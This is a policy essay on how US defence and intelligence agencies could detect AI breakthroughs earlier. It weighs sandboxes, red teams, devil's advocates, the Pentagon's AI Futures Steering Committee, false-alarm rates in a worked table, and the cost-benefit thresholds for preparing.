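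According to *Pentagon officials boast of using AI to generate Congress reports* (Hale, 2026), some 1.5 million Pentagon workers were using a departmental service called GenAI.mil by June 2026, and officials boasted of using it to write reports to Congress. Such wide use helps people understand today's models, but it is a weaker source of warning. Pentagon employees were reportedly using DeepSeek in the autumn of 2024, and nobody seems to have turned their experience into a report. Users need somewhere to report that a model is better than expected.

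Congress has both restricted and widened government staff's access to AI. Its defence authorisation act for 2026 bans DeepSeek and some other foreign AI products from government use (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026, *The NDAA*). That is sensible for most government work, but a testing team has to work with the models that everyone else must avoid. The same act calls for "sandboxes", isolated systems where staff with little technical skill can experiment. A sandbox with GPT-3 would have been useful to an NSA linguist in 2021.

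The act also orders a standard assessment of the Pentagon's AI systems, but the first round is not due until January 2028. It covers only systems with at least 500 users a year and leaves out those used purely for research, so it excludes the systems where a new ability is likely to appear first.

Agencies would also get better early warning by training small models themselves, because people who train models can judge a rumour from a laboratory faster than people who only read about them. Training a series of small models in 2020, for perhaps a million dollars, would have been the best step an agency could have taken entirely on its own to be less surprised by ChatGPT.

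The case for exchanging staff with industry rests more on reasoning than on results. Katz and Allen found that teams performed best when their members had worked together for two to four years, which supports rotation. Because security clearances take time, an agency can more easily send a mathematician to a company for a year than bring in an engineer. The risk is that the mathematician stays at the company for several times the salary.

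### Dissenters and reviewers

The agencies had people who could have imagined ChatGPT, so some remedies aim to make somebody argue for the unpopular view. Langan Riekhof and Lin propose a permanent devil's advocate for policymakers, who would force officials to draw up plans for events they think unlikely. Intelligence agencies in the United States and Israel have had contrarian units for decades, but the devil's advocate would work closer to the decision.

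The record of devil's advocate units is mixed at best. Israel had one in October 2023, and the Hamas attack still came as a surprise. Colleagues can easily discount a person who is paid to disagree. In experiments published in 2001, the psychologist Charlan Nemeth found that groups thought more originally when a member really held the minority view than when someone played the part. An agency might do better to find an employee who already believes in a technology their colleagues dismiss, and give that person a small budget. Such people had evidence for their view and were not hard to find in 2020, since 17 per cent of language researchers still believed in scaling two years later, when saying so took no courage.

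Red teams, which play the part of an adversary, are more promising for technology because they can run experiments. Langan Riekhof and Lin want scientists to work under the constraints a rival faces. A team given a few dozen of Nvidia's H800 chips, which have slowed links, and told to train a good model anyway would probably have run into the problem of slow links within weeks, and might have found some of DeepSeek's solutions. Such exercises fail when the players assume the rival thinks as they do, so engineers used to plentiful chips would need to resist asking for more.

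Outside reviewers could check whether an agency is measuring the right things. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that under the June order the NSA's director both sets the standard for a covered model and judges who meets it. It proposes independent assessment by federally funded research centres, which do not depend on developers' money and already have secure buildings and cleared staff. But one of its candidates, MIT Lincoln Laboratory, left general AI out of its 2019 study. Assessors who are independent of the companies can still share the government's assumptions, so this arrangement would improve fairness more than early warning.

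Reviews also help only if somebody acts on them. In October 2026 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined the Pentagon's oversight of responsible AI. Its report, *Artificial Intelligence*, found problems with collaboration and staffing, and suggested that Congress consider ordering the department to carry out the GAO's earlier recommendations on similar matters. The office in charge had filled three of its ten authorised posts by February, according to *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026). Zegart counted hundreds of such neglected recommendations before 2001.

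### The Pentagon's steering committee

Congress has at least made a specific body responsible for AI foresight, the Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee (AGORA, *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535*, 2025). Its two leaders are the deputy defense secretary and the military's second-ranking officer, the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs. The committee must analyse where advanced AI is heading over several time horizons, assess what adversaries are doing, and write a policy for systems "more advanced than any existing" ones. It must meet at least every three months, report by 31 January 2027, and publish the unclassified part of its report. It disbands at the end of 2027.

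If a committee like this had existed in 2021, someone would have had a duty to ask about language models. Its members can also move money and people, which is where the agencies were weakest. But Basumallik and colleagues point out that the committee has no staff or budget of its own and may meet only three or four times before its report is due. Busy principals may also send subordinates in their place. As of 30 June 2026, three months after the deadline for creating the committee, there was no public sign that it existed, though the law does not require an announcement.

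Nearly all thirteen offices named in the law belong to senior commanders and administrators, so the committee will depend on others to learn how models improve. Senator Jim Banks asked for a briefing in March, and steady interest from even one senator may decide whether the committee has any effect. A useful test of the January report will be whether it contains forecasts with dates and numbers that someone can score a year later.

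### How many alarms will be false

If these remedies work and an office starts to flag technologies, it will have plenty of material. Langan Riekhof and Lin write that papers, patents and commercial activity give ample early warning, and that the hard part is sorting them. They also mention cold fusion, a supposed source of limitless energy that would have justified the most urgent warning in 1989 if it had been real.

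Suppose the office watches 20 technologies, of which one will matter. Its test has an 80 per cent chance of catching the important one and a 10 per cent chance of wrongly flagging each of the others. On average it raises 0.8 correct alarms and 0.1 × 19 = 1.9 false ones, so only about 30 per cent of its alarms are correct. Most alarms are false, even though the test is good, because 19 of the 20 technologies will not matter.

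The office can change its rule. Where there are two tests, the table treats their errors as independent, which is optimistic because two analysts who read the same papers tend to make the same mistakes.

| When the office raises an alarm | Alarms per 20 technologies | Share of alarms that are right | Chance of missing the one that matters |
|---|---|---|---|
| One test flags it | 2.7 | 30% | 20% |
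| Both of two tests flag it | 0.8 | 77% | 36% |
| Either of two tests flags it | 4.6 | 21% | 4% |
| A better test flags it (catches 90%, wrongly flags 5%) | 1.9 | 49% | 10% |

The middle two rows quantify Betts's objection that each remedy creates a new problem. Requiring agreement makes the alarms believable but almost doubles the chance of a miss. Acting on any sign nearly eliminates misses but gives the director far too many false alarms. A review held after a surprise will usually push towards more alarms.

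His objection has much less force against the better test in the last row, which reduces both kinds of error. Most of the reforms he had in mind rearranged the people who looked at the evidence. Running the model, comparing it with its rivals, or putting someone in the laboratory adds evidence the agency did not have. These steps can still go wrong, because officials with privileged access to five American companies may stop looking at anyone else, just as OpenAI did. That risk is a reason to spread the effort more widely, not to abandon it.

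### When to prepare

An alarm that is right 30 per cent of the time can be worth acting on, though many officials would ignore it. Let C be the cost of preparing, L the loss that preparing would avoid, and p the probability that the technology matters. Preparing costs C whatever happens, and doing nothing costs p × L on average, so preparing is worthwhile when p is greater than C/L.

The White House estimated in 2024 that moving federal systems, excluding national security systems, to post-quantum cryptography would cost about $7.1 billion over a decade. If the move would avoid a loss of $100 billion, an illustrative figure, it is worth making when the chance of that loss is above about 7 per cent, so a warning that put the chance at 30 per cent would be more than enough. At the other extreme, a week's trial of GPT-3 in 2021 might have cost an agency $10,000 in staff time and fees. If a year's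 notice was worth $10 million to the agency, the trial made sense even with a one-in-a-thousand chance of providing it.

The loss in the formula includes only what preparation would prevent. The Turing Institute could not have stopped American companies from leading, so early warning was worth less to it in that respect than the size of the event suggests.

False alarms damage an office's standing as well as wasting money, as David Elazar found in 1973. If K is that damage, preparing is worthwhile only when p exceeds (C + K)/(L + K). With C at 1 and L at 10, the threshold is 10 per cent without K, and a K of 2 raises it to 25 per cent. An office can keep K small by telling its readers in advance that it expects two alarms in three to be false, and by giving each alarm a probability. Elazar's colleagues might have listened to him in October if he had given his May warning a probability of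 one in three.

The formula favours small first steps because they cost little and change p. An office that hears of an odd result can spend a week on it, then a month, and request substantial funding only if the evidence has improved.

### Preparing without a forecast

No set of tests will catch every surprise, so Langan Riekhof and Lin give as much weight to resilience, the ability to absorb events that nobody predicted. Their measures include standing teams of experts, response plans that officials have rehearsed, and agreed ways of telling the public what is happening. Several Nordic countries already send citizens crisis handbooks.

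The best evidence for this view is the Air Force's filters of 1949 and the post-quantum standards of 2026, which both helped even though nobody had forecast the event correctly. In May 2026 Langan Riekhof and Lin suggested that agencies rehearse for the day when someone can read past secrets. They were thinking of quantum computers, but the same rehearsal would have been useful in December.

For language models, resilience would have meant doing routine preparation in advance. In 2019, an agency could have settled how to accredit a model for a secret network, and whether buying one counts as collecting its data, without knowing which model the answers would apply to. According to Basumallik and colleagues, a presidential memorandum of June 2026 gave the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies 120 days to revise their purchasing so that they could quickly bring in new models from several vendors.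 Using several vendors also protects an agency in a dispute with one of them, such as the Pentagon's with Anthropic in February.

Resilience takes resources, and someone needs at least a rough forecast of the threats to decide which protections to build. The new encryption standards might also turn out weaker than expected, so engineers now try to design systems whose algorithms they can swap quickly.

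Contingency planning also changes who is held responsible for a failure. Langan Riekhof and Lin want reviewers to ask why no contingency plan existed and what consequences the delay had, as well as why nobody gave warning. They argue that policymakers who can blame the analysts escape responsibility for their own inaction. Although analysts in 2021 could not have named the month when ChatGPT would appear, directors could have asked for a plan in case machines learned to write.
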